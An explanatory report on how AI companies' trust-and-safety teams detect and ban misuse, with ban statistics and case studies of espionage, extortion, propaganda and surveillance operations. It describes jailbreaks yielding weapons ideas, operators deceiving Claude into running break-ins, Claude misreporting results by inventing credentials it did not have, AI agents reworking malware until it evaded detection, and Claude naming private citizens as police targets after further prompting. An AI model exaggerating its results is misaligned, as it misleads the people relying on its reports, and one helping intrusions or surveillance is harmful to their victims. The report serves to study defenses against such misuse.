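# Trust-and-safety teams as a defense against catastrophic AI misuse

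## What does a trust-and-safety team at an AI company do?

Trust and safety is the work of writing rules for a product's use, detecting violations and acting on them. Social networks, marketplaces and e-mail providers developed the practice to combat spam, fraud, harassment and illegal images. Companies that sell access to AI models have adopted its methods and many of its job titles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the department on its jobs site as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides the work among teams such as Integrity, Product Policy, and Intelligence and Investigations.

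*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts in established trust-and-safety work. They came from five domains that earlier literature had marked as most pressing: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Weapons that could kill thousands are not a separate domain. The researchers, most of them at Google, describe a field that long reacted to harm after it happened and now tries to build protection into products beforehand. OpenAI at one point moved the other way. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and announced that it would monitor for violations instead, according to the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). For most users, the team's work now begins after they have access.

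### One case, from rule to referral

Suppose someone starts planning an attack on a crowd with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the main source for what happens next, and Anthropic's practice is included where it adds something.

To act on the case, the team needs a rule from the company's usage policy, which is the published list of forbidden uses of its models. OpenAI's list, in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, forbids terrorism and violence, the development, procurement or use of weapons, and attempts to get around the company's safeguards. It also forbids real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. OpenAI considers how serious an offense is later, when it decides on a penalty. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed on weapons. Among other things, it forbids any work to make a biological or chemical agent more lethal or more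 transmissible, and the disruption of power grids or water treatment. Both companies can act on a breach of their policies without proving a crime.

To detect misuse, OpenAI runs classifiers (models that read prompts or answers and flag or block prohibited content) together with reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Platforms have long used hash-matching to find images of child abuse, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that it still accounts for 12,614 of the 15,079 child-safety reports the company filed in the first half of 2026. But hash-matching can't detect an attack plan that a user is still writing, because it only recognizes files that have already been catalogued. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists reports from other users as a source of leads,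 but these will seldom reveal a planned attack because other users don't see private conversations with a chatbot.

Trust-and-safety teams also use classifiers and monitor usage, which means reviewing activity across messages, sessions or accounts, often after the model has answered. OpenAI explains that one message may look harmless even when a long conversation, or several conversations, add up to something worse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company summarizes individual exchanges and then searches the summaries for account-level problems. Anthropic uses this technique to monitor for possible cyber misuse and to monitor models that operate a computer.

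Under OpenAI's stated process, human reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, because software can detect a signal without identifying intent. They dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case up for closer review. It is less clear how many flags people review. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that trained personnel assess flagged accounts and conversations, but its moderation page, updated a week later, says only that the team "may review flagged content". Anthropic's older *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger some actions automatically, while people audit the automation and decide edge cases. The number of bans also suggests that some are automated, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and its staff can hardly have reviewed each one.

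If the reviewer finds a violation, a lesser offense may bring a warning. According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, a warning leaves the account open, but further violations can close it permanently. Anthropic's penalties range from a warning, through throttled or limited use, to suspension and termination. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for help with violence and aims to revoke access as soon as it has established a bannable offense. Revoking an account's access to the service is called an account ban. Because a banned user can come back through another account, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Such a return is called ban evasion, a term that also covers use by people the company never permitted, such as those in countries it does not serve.

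A banned user can appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, its users reach the appeal form by logging in to the banned account, where they can also export their data or delete the account. Appeals exist because companies sometimes flag harmless users or messages as harmful. Some of these false positives are unavoidable because much of biology and computer security is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. A vaccine researcher's question can look very much like a weapon-maker's. Anthropic therefore tells users that running into a block is not in itself a violation. It reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026. Appeals don't help a company find attackers its classifiers missed, since those attackers have no reason to contact it.

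OpenAI sends the limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. When the abuse looks organized, the work becomes threat intelligence, which means investigating the abusers to learn who they are, what they do and how they connect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides this work into six steps: detect the activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone, disrupt it by banning the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share the findings. Anthropic attributes activity only "where the evidence allows", so it can ban accounts without learning who held them.

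If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI reports the user to the police. The company makes this kind of report, called a law-enforcement referral, on its own initiative rather than in response to a warrant.

### Who does the work

Policy writers at Anthropic draft the rules and weigh five kinds of possible harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. They also bring in outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and radicalization, who test the model with difficult prompts and compare its answers with the policy. The results affect both the rules and training, because the same department works with the staff who fine-tune Claude.

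Engineers build the tools that detect violations of the rules. Anthropic's job posting *Machine Learning Engineer, Safeguards* describes a role training models to detect harmful behavior. Other engineers build the monitoring systems in which those models run. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, while keeping computing costs low and disrupting few harmless users.

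Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) describes the reviewer's job most clearly. The analyst reviews flagged content and accounts, documents each decision and escalates novel, ambiguous or severe cases, on weekends if needed. Applicants need knowledge of offensive hacking techniques and experience of reviewing content or enforcing policy "at volume". The job pays a specialist's salary of $285,000 to $330,000 a year. Not all reviewers are specialists, however. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) describes a colleague who handles identity checks and access restrictions, and who works with contractors, writes their playbooks and checks the quality of their decisions.

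Investigators handle cases that the review queue cannot settle or never received. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* posting requires at least twelve years' experience with violent offenders, extremists or similar cases. The investigator responds to urgent threats to life, especially those that existing tools have missed. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)*, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, is a role covering only the biological and chemical ones. Anthropic has advertised for an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms on the job board of Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement. Both companies have thus added specialist roles in mass-casualty weapons to a structure that otherwise looks much like a platform's. Job postings are good evidence of what a company wants done, but not of how many people do it or how often they get it right.

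Anthropic's cyber analysts are also meant to report gaps in the rules to the policy designers and classifier errors to the engineers, who use these reports to improve precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that get flagged). Investigators' findings also inform new classifiers. Much of the system's improvement therefore depends on finding misuse that people have already attempted, though both companies also test their models before release.

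### What changes when the product is a model

A social network's moderators mostly judge what a user has posted. An AI company may also hold the questions, drafts and false starts that came before the post. In a propaganda campaign, for example, it can see the instruction to write two hundred comments in different voices, while the network sees only the comments. This could matter a great deal when someone is planning an attack, because they may post nothing publicly until the attack. One limit, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that a user may never mention the target, the means or the timing.

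Other limits come from how a customer reaches the model. Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers. A reseller, which sells others access through accounts it controls, stands between the company and the actual user. OpenAI's new policy requires anyone offering such direct access to its models to get OpenAI's approval first. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's service, so the developer's trust-and-safety team has no activity to monitor.

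The company can also refuse dangerous requests. Developers train their models to decline them, and Anthropic's classifiers can intervene during a conversation by adding instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, by stopping it. A jailbreak is an input that defeats these safeguards and makes the model give help they are meant to withhold. Platforms can block a post before it appears, but a refusal acts earlier, by limiting the user's ability to prepare it. A company can also restrict a whole capability. When Anthropic tested a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the feature could help spammers, so before launch it built new detection and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Refusals also hinder legitimate specialists, and companies have begun to address this with trusted access programs, which give sensitive capabilities only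 to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic runs one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Despite these advantages, AI companies are limited because the harm happens outside their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which draws on two years of investigations, describes abusers who combine AI with websites and social media accounts. They sometimes use different companies' models at different stages of one operation, so each company sees only part of it. A platform can protect people who have not yet seen a fraudulent advertisement by deleting it, but an AI company cannot delete an answer that the user has already read and copied, and banning the user only prevents further help. Reporting requirements can also be a poor fit. The European Union's Digital Services Act was written largely with platforms in mind, and Anthropic noted in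 its report under the law that the prescribed templates do not always suit a service like Claude.

### Catastrophic misuse and three kinds of actor

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the scale of mass casualties or the failure of critical systems. This definition excludes accidents and the vast majority of the cases trust-and-safety teams handle, however cruel or damaging. The hypothetical attack on a crowd might or might not qualify, depending on the method used.

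How much a company can do about catastrophic misuse depends heavily on who is attempting it. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI model than without it.

An unskilled individual has a motive but no relevant training, no laboratory and little money. He therefore needs a lot of help, and he probably has to ask for it in plain terms because he does not know the professional ones. A model could give him a large uplift if it is good enough to make up for what he lacks. He is also the kind of attacker a classifier is most likely to detect.

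Members of a skilled small group have some money and have studied or worked in a relevant field. They need help with particular obstacles, and their questions may be hard to tell from those of honest people in the field. They can also spread their work across several accounts, with no one account containing the whole plan. Teams can treat a lone specialist the same way for most purposes, because what people ask depends more on their training than on how many of them there are.

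A state-backed program employs experts, owns facilities and can wait. It may want a model mainly to work faster. If one company bans it, it has the money and legal cover to obtain access under another name, or to run an open-weight model on its own machines. Its staff may do only a small fraction of their work, if any, in a commercial chatbot.

Real cases will not fit these types neatly, but the distinctions matter because evidence about one type does not carry over to another. For example, a team that reliably stops unskilled individuals has shown little about whether it could stop a state.

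Trust-and-safety teams inherited their methods from settings where failure is routine. A spam filter that stops 99 messages in 100 is a good filter. The message it misses wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, and engineers can learn from it. If 99 of 100 groups seeking help with a mass-casualty weapon failed to get it, one group would still have it. That group would face other obstacles before it could kill anyone, so the comparison is inexact, but no company could treat its success as an acceptable error rate. It is an open question whether methods meant to keep abuse at a tolerable level also work when even one success is intolerable.

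## How well did these methods work against spam, fraud and state campaigns on older platforms?

Spammers and most fraudsters are numerous, but they want money, which makes them easier to stop. An attempt is worth making only if the expected income (the chance of success multiplied by the payoff) exceeds the cost. Suppose a spammer pays $1,000 to send a million messages, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $200 to him. He takes $2,000 from ten people. If a filter stops 60% of the messages, he takes only $800 from four people, which is less than he spent. Even this mediocre filter would make a sensible spammer give up, although four people still lose their money.

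Defenders can also raise attackers' costs. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023), written for people building the trust-and-safety profession, takes this argument from computer security. If potential victims warn one another, each tool stays profitable for a shorter time, so the attacker has to buy or build new ones more often and spends more for every dollar stolen.

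Banks and platforms accept some losses from fraud and try to keep them small. Catching the last few frauds would take more staff and block more honest customers, and at some point this costs more than the fraud itself.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at about 0.002% of the value of all transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024, or €2 in every €100,000. The rate was stable, although the total value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion in a year. The two institutions found that strong customer authentication, which makes payers prove their identity in more than one way, still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for.

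Criminals have responded by persuading customers to make the payment themselves. Payment Expert (2025), a trade publication, reports from the same data that fraudulent credit transfers totaled €2.5 billion, more than half of it from manipulation of the payer. An identity check can't prevent this kind of fraud, because the person paying is the customer.

Fake accounts are harder to keep down. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, acted against 1.1 billion of them on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, yet estimated that fakes still made up about 5% of the site's daily users, up from 4% the quarter before. In 2019 the company announced that it had disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in a single quarter (Youn, 2019, *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*). Its estimate then was also 5%, but of monthly users. Daily and monthly figures can't be compared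 exactly, but nearly seven years of mass removals seem to have contained the problem without shrinking it much.

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* advertises that Meta found 99.9% of the fake accounts it removed that quarter before anyone reported them. This figure leaves out the fakes that Meta missed, so it doesn't measure what share of all fakes the company catches. The removal totals in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* understate its enforcement because they leave out the millions of sign-ups that its software blocks every day.

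Meta also accepts errors against honest users. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covering the first half of 2026, puts enforcement precision on Facebook at about 91%, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake. A social network can tolerate this error rate when the usual harm is a wrongly deleted post.

### Why volume helps the defender

High volume makes the filters good, because engineers train classifiers on examples and spammers supply millions of them. Engineers also get feedback quickly. If a new filter misses a common scam, complaints arrive within days and the engineers can try again, though more people fall victim in the meantime.

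Creating accounts in bulk also leaves patterns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that someone had apparently stockpiled for later scams. The accounts had done almost nothing, so ordinary classifiers had little activity to analyze. But their creator had used software to generate the names, including Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use. Someone who opened five accounts by hand would not have left such a large pattern, and Meta might never have noticed them.

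Repetition can keep an overloaded system from failing. Kelley and colleagues recount that in 2023 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, received a million reports in one day for the first time because of a single viral meme. The center coped only because software could group the duplicates, whereas different images would each have needed a separate assessment.

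Platforms can't rely on complaints alone to tell whether a filter works, because some victims don't know they were cheated. Meta removed about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. Donors expected nothing in return, so many never learned of the fraud and had no reason to report it.

Even a successful defense often moves criminals elsewhere. User reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% as Meta got better at detecting fake videos of them. Scammers then turned to impersonating doctors, soldiers and financial advisors, whose identities are harder to check. Something similar happened with the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminals hold trafficked workers and force them to defraud strangers online. In May 2026 Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups in a joint operation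 with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies. Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze over $3 million and the Thai police arrested 63 people. Yet similar operations have been appearing in new countries, and Sri Lanka alone has arrested more than a thousand foreigners linked to cybercrime.

Meta itself concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." A platform can still count displacement as a success if the criminals move on to another company's users, but the public gains less from it.

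### State campaigns that kept coming back

Making accounts unprofitable won't stop a government that pays for propaganda, because it doesn't need them to earn money. Defenders can only make the campaign expensive or ineffective.

The longest record concerns a Chinese operation that Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE and others call Spamouflage. Google has tracked it since 2019. *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* reports that Google had by then closed 100,960 of the network's accounts. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, reports that the company disrupted another 65,000 instances in 2023 and more than 175,000 over the operation's lifetime. Meta found the operation on more than 50 apps and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency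 and Collaboration* (2023).

None of this ended the operation. It bought its accounts from bulk sellers, so each closure cost it roughly the price of a replacement. A large Chinese network was still active in 2026, when Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) listed 1,763 YouTube channels closed in April and 5,090 in May. The entries don't name DRAGONBRIDGE, so this may be a different network, but Google calls the investigation "ongoing".

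The operation did fail to find an audience. Of the more than 57,000 YouTube channels that Google disabled in 2023, 80% had no subscribers, and most of the little engagement that the videos received came from the network's own accounts. Butler treats this as a continuing failure, and on these numbers he is right, but it is less clear how much credit the defenders deserve. Google blames the low quality of the content, which was often garbled or badly translated and in one case still contained a designer's placeholder text. The figures also cover only the channels that Google found. Investigators at Mandiant, a security firm, saw a small part of the campaign get more engagement from apparently real users, mostly on X.

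A Russian campaign known as Doppelganger has been almost as persistent. Meta first disrupted it in 2022 and was still blocking its websites and fake accounts a year later. Its activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026 but resumed in March with messages aimed at Hungary's election. By late May the campaign was again targeting France and Germany. Meta says that its automated systems usually block the campaign's advertisements before anyone sees them. Doppelganger's operators have also started smaller campaigns with different methods. Meta attributes this to years of pressure and argues that constant change lowers the quality of the propaganda.

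A small campaign can still be effective. Meta also removed a network of only 38 accounts and pages in France and Spain, probably working for Russian clients. About 184,200 accounts followed the pages. Some of these followers may have been fake, but the operators had deliberately built a real audience before introducing political content. The network may well have reached more people than tens of thousands of empty YouTube channels, and Meta had far fewer chances to notice it.

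An influence campaign has to stay visible and keep posting, so investigators who miss it one month can catch it the next, when it has done only part of its damage. They do not get that second chance against someone who needs to succeed only once.

### Terrorist videos and shared fingerprints

Terrorist groups also return after removal. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets belonging to one organization that was trying to re-establish itself on the company's platforms. Meta built automated enforcement with language models to keep the group off and referred credible threats to the police. Finding a group's members takes investigation, but platforms can find its propaganda faster because supporters tend to share the same files repeatedly.

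Companies use hash-matching to block known images of child abuse. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that the images in circulation historically numbered several hundred thousand, few enough to catalogue. Software converts each image into a perceptual hash, a short code calculated from how the image looks, so a slightly altered copy gets the same code or a very similar one. An ordinary file fingerprint would change completely. Once one company has confirmed that an image is illegal, it can add the code to a shared list. Other companies compare new uploads with the list and block matches, without exchanging the image or having a reviewer look at it.

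The list for terrorist material belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. In early 2024 the list held over 2.3 million codes for 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Sharing helps small companies most, since they can use the findings of investigators they could not afford to hire.

Even when platforms share hashes, hash-matching can only detect items that somebody has already catalogued. Loosening the comparison wouldn't help, because a new photograph may look no more like the catalogued ones than an innocent picture does.

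The attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 shows both the strength and the limit of fingerprinting. A gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The video was new, so there was no existing fingerprint to match it against. Facebook said in the following days that fewer than 200 people had watched the live broadcast and that nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. Up to 300,000 copies, a fifth of those Facebook found, therefore got onto the site. These figures exclude copies that it never found. Copies were hard to catch partly because users had edited the video, and Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions.

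Blocking four in five copies of the footage surely spared many people from seeing the murders, and it denied the gunman some of the publicity he wanted. But blocking could begin only after the attack had produced footage to recognize.

### What practitioners expected from generative AI

Generative AI threatens the advantage that defenders get from repetition. A scammer can now send a million messages that all differ, and a propagandist can keep producing new images that match no list of known ones. Kelley and colleagues asked their 43 experts how this would affect their work. The experts came from 15 countries and from companies, universities and civil society. They met in five workshops, one per field, at Google offices in Asia, Europe and North America between March 2024 and January 2025. In each six-hour workshop, participants described their experiences with generative AI, heard a presentation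 about it, predicted changes over the next year or two and discussed how attackers might use it. At the end, each participant was to write a short story, set two years ahead, about AI reducing harm in their field.

Participants in every field reported or expected more harmful material, produced faster and by less skilled people. A fraudster who once wrote to a handful of victims could supervise many chatbots doing the same. Propagandists could work in languages they don't speak. A child-safety expert described new, nearly photorealistic abuse images of a victim who is now an adult. Fingerprints of the old images might not catch the new ones. The same expert said some workloads were growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated.

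Two remarks from the workshop bear directly on catastrophic misuse. An expert on violent extremism said that his attempts to jailbreak earlier chatbots had produced ideas about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is evidence that the safeguards failed, but nobody in the workshop tested whether the ideas would have helped someone build or use a weapon. An expert on harassment said that abusers were turning to open-weight models as commercial chatbots became better protected. If she is right, better safeguards at the leading companies displace some misuse, as scam enforcement does.

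Several participants complained that companies spend too much time and money speculating about extreme risks from future AI while people are suffering harm now. Trust-and-safety teams have limited staff, so hiring a specialist in biological weapons may mean not hiring someone to handle child abuse or fraud.

The experts hoped that AI would help defenders review far more material, including in languages for which companies have few moderators. It could also sort the worst images so that people have to look at fewer of them, and trace the money and communications behind scams. Some also hoped to use it for persuasive messages against extremism. One participant feared that if software handled all the obvious hate speech, human moderators would be left with ambiguous cases, and executives might conclude from the statistics that the moderators were doing little and could be laid off.

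The overall prediction was an arms race in which attackers gain first and defenders catch up later. The evidence for the attackers' gains is stronger, because participants had already seen many of the attacks they described. Much of the promised defense was still only planned or hoped for, and the researchers had explicitly asked for optimistic stories. The researchers acknowledge that the workshops may have shaped the answers, and they warn against generalizing from one group per field. Participants also knew that Google, which sells AI models, was running the study.

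Every covert influence network in Meta's report on the first half of 2026 used generative AI in some form, yet investigators still found these networks through their behavior, technical traces and the connections between accounts. Scammers also used AI at every stage but had not managed to automate the whole business, partly because they still had to move and launder money. So AI has not yet overwhelmed the defenders on Meta's platforms, as far as the company can judge from the networks it caught. The signals Meta relies on come mostly from many accounts acting together or from repeated contact with victims, and a person alone with a chatbot may produce neither.

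## What have AI companies' teams caught?

AI companies publish counts of the accounts they ban and detailed reports on a small number of investigations. The counts cover millions of accounts but don't show what the people behind them were doing, so most of what outsiders know about the abusers these companies catch comes from the reports.

### Millions of bans

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, the first period in its published series, and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It reported banning 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

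| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals | Rules named as grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 | Usage Policy, terms of service, Supported Region Policy |

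The four totals may not cover the same kinds of bans. In the first two editions, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also named its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. Someone in an excluded country who asks for help with a cover letter violates that policy without doing anything dangerous. Anthropic hasn't said whether it started counting such bans in 2026 or had always counted them, and it doesn't break down the totals by reason. The change in wording can't explain the latest jump, though, because the last two editions name the same grounds.

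Accounts opened in bulk are a more likely cause. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that register thousands of accounts under false identities, partly for Chinese companies that covertly copy Claude's abilities. If a reseller replaces every closed account with a new one, the number of closed accounts can keep growing while the number of people using Claude stays the same. This is a guess, since Anthropic hasn't explained the increase.

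Appeals have risen with bans, staying at three to five per hundred. About 11% of appeals succeeded in 2026, compared with 3 or 4% before. Faster enforcement may have banned more honest users, or reviewers may have become more forgiving. The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of the bans, but that isn't Anthropic's error rate, because most banned users never appeal and some of them may have been innocent.

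Two of Anthropic's cases show why a ban total doesn't measure how much danger a company has averted. A man in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A consultant in Mali with a single subscription used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The propagandist can count 29 times as much as the consultant in a ban total. Banning the consultant ended his work with Claude, but the platform keeps running because the intelligence service had installed it on its own machines with a local AI model.

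Turning ban totals into an estimate of danger averted would require knowing how many banned users would have done serious harm, how much the ban hindered them and how many similar users remained. Anthropic hasn't published any of these numbers, and it probably couldn't work out the last one.

### What 832 banned accounts were used for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked much more closely at a small group of users, analyzing 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of these accounts, and the company's investigators had found others. The sample isn't random, because the researchers chose accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the user's methods. It therefore leaves out people whom the company banned quickly or understood poorly.

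For each account, the researchers summarized the activity and matched it against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods hackers use. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the activity caused or could have caused. Risk formulas in computer security usually multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Because the researchers added them instead, someone who had built working malware but had no known victims could still get a high score. The score therefore rates how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

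Most of the activity was preparation for attacks, and users of 560 accounts, or 67%, had sought help with developing malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, were involved in lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique distinguished dangerous users as well. The signals that investigators traditionally rely on, a user's apparent technical skill and the number of techniques used, correlated only weakly with the rest of the score.

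The most widely quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving toward riskier uses of AI without becoming more skilled. Requests to search a victim's network for user accounts became more common and requests to write phishing messages became less common, which gives their conclusion some support. But the researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Sample selection could also explain some of it. If Anthropic's investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly as the year went on, more of those cases would have qualified for the study. The researchers also use "account" and "actor" interchangeably, so one person with several accounts may appear several times.

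The study is better evidence of what hackers ask for than of how many dangerous hackers exist. Most of the hackers Anthropic caught wanted help making tools to use elsewhere, where the company could no longer see them.

### Three hacking operations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built a system around Claude Code, a programming tool, in which several copies of Claude worked together on break-ins. People picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen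 data by intelligence value.

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of the requests, which reached several per second. But Claude often exaggerated its findings, and it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

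The operators deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The activity went on long enough that it eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets and extracted data from at least one technology company. It had apparently also passed its access on to other teams, and banning accounts from Claude could not remove those teams from the victims' networks. Guru and colleagues say the systems the group entered included critical infrastructure, though neither account mentions an attempt to shut anything down.

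GTG-20006 is a Russian-linked espionage actor. Its methods and targets fit those of Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the actor had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defense companies. AI did much of the work at every stage, from researching targets and setting up phishing websites to organizing hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the actor's malware, AI agents modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. People still chose the targets and refined the instructions.

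If attackers can routinely use AI to rebuild their tools, sharing warnings about those tools will hinder them less than it used to. Anthropic argues that AI shifts the burden back to defenders, but adds "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how quickly the attackers rebuilt their tools.

The actor had already copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stolen the development kit for a drone's vision system, and taken mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. It had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. To reach hotel guests connected with Ukraine, it had tampered with the systems of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it found the actor or how long the actor had been using Claude.

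The third operation was criminal. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. It tracks these groups as GTG-50014. One French-speaking operator had an automated system download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. With a working key, the affiliates could give Claude a general goal and let it explore the victim's systems, write the necessary programs and keep trying until it had the data. The operators often didn't understand those systems themselves.

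In these attacks, one affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a ransom. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They broke into a software company and got data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and a similar attack on another software company exposed thousands more. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic presents this only as the criminals' claim, and it is the closest the case comes to an attack on critical systems.

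Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts and contacted the authorities and the victims. It again hasn't disclosed how it detected the affiliates. The bans and warnings may well have protected other companies, but they couldn't retrieve data that the criminals had already copied.

### Propaganda, surveillance, scams and weapons

Access to users' drafts helps AI companies catch propagandists early. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine influence operations. In one, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, slanted to favor the agency's apparent clients. More than 250 fake accounts promoted them on X, but hardly any real readers responded.

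OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two similarly unsuccessful influence operations. ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to Chinese operators produced comments and cartoons blaming data centers for high electricity prices or attacking American tariffs. OpenAI rated the activity in the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that first post it.

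Claude-written propaganda spread furthest when the propagandist already had an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write daily material for a local radio station, and the operation rated a four on the same scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some posts a Russian-linked network generated in a single batch got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. If so, cutting off a propagandist's access to an AI model may reduce how much he produces without much effect on how many people see it.

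Refusals had mixed effects. ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later had it edit status reports, which led OpenAI to conclude that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports also described a much larger harassment program, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the program's own machines. The refusal therefore withheld some help from a program that evidently didn't depend on it, but the user's reports gave OpenAI a view of the program that few outsiders have had.

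In a more direct failure among Anthropic's surveillance cases, Claude refused to write a report for a Chinese user on people who might cause unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Another operator, apparently a contractor for Chinese state security, used Claude to try to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the recruiting messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Claude declined some of the operator's requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

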